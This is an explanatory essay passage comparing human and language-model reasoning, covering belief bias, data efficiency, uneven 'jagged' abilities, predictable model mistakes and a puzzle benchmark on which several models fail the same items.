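The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people get this wrong, often by choosing A and 4. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox reworded the problem for students as a rule about the drinking age, with cards for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. About three quarters correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, but almost nobody solved the version with letters and numbers.

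People's beliefs can also interfere with their reasoning. For example, someone might argue that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises allow every addictive thing to be a cigarette. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted about 70% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 10% of those with unbelievable ones. GPT-4 made a similar mistake when it decoded a cipher into a likely sentence instead of the correct one.

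People also become less accurate on unfamiliar content, so a fall in accuracy isn't enough to show that a system can't reason. The results with base 9 and shuffled alphabets still count against the models tested, but the difference between models and people is one of degree and depends on the task.

Human scores also need checking. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines a claim that LLMs understand simple statements less well than people do, and argues that the original comparison overestimated people, underestimated the models, and included some questions that were hard for both. The 28.5% of people who chose to walk to the car wash probably answered too quickly, and few of them would actually leave without the car.

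### How much data each needs

The strongest part of Sutskever's case is that people learn from far less data. Meta trained Llama 3, the model with the heads for abstract roles, on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times the perhaps 100 million words that a child hears or reads by the age of 13. Sutskever says that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and wouldn't make some of the mistakes that models make.

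The ratio overstates the difference for any single skill, because Llama also learned programming, law and several languages from those tokens. Children also learn from what they see and touch, and they may inherit some abilities through evolution. Sutskever accepts the evolutionary explanation for vision, recalling that he was good at recognising cars at five, although he had seen little of the world. A teenager who learns to drive in only about ten hours may be relying on the same inherited abilities.

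He thinks evolution explains less about people's skill at mathematics and programming, which are too recent for people to have evolved a talent for them. If people still learn these skills quickly and reliably, they may have a better way of learning. This is a reasonable argument, but mathematics may use much older abilities to judge quantities and locations.

A model that needs a lot of training data can still need little data in each new situation. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than a typical person, after far more training than any person receives. The number of actions may be all that matters to someone choosing a system for such a game, but the total amount of data matters for subjects where little data exists.

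### Which mistakes to expect

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell (2026) writes that people who have one skill often have similar skills, but that this isn't true of AI. She and others call such uneven ability *jagged*. Someone who can solve a scrambled 15 puzzle can also finish one that needs a single move, so we might naturally assume the same of Bhatia's network.

This is also why exams designed for people can mislead when language models take them. A bar exam tests a small part of what a lawyer needs and relies on the fact that people who have that part usually have the rest. Mitchell points out that the people who design such exams assume the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet.

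Her claim about AI skills goes a little too far. Wu, Xue and colleagues found that models with better general reasoning usually avoided more traps, so one ability helps predict another. It is much less useful for predicting which questions a particular model will get wrong. Similarly, when fine-tuned models judged pairs of sentences, their results on one unfamiliar test didn't reliably predict their results on another.

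Some of a language model's mistakes are predictable. The model is more likely to get a question wrong when it closely resembles a famous riddle but has a different answer, or when it includes a prominent but irrelevant number. A person wouldn't find these questions hard, so a manager who checks an AI system's work as they would check a new employee's may look in the wrong places.

A second model may not catch the mistakes either. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine models on 255 puzzles that people had written for an online forum, including riddles, ciphers and lateral-thinking problems. GPT-6.1 scored highest, at 74.8%, but the models tended to fail on the same puzzles, and all nine failed on 17. The second-best model solved only one puzzle that GPT-6.1 missed.
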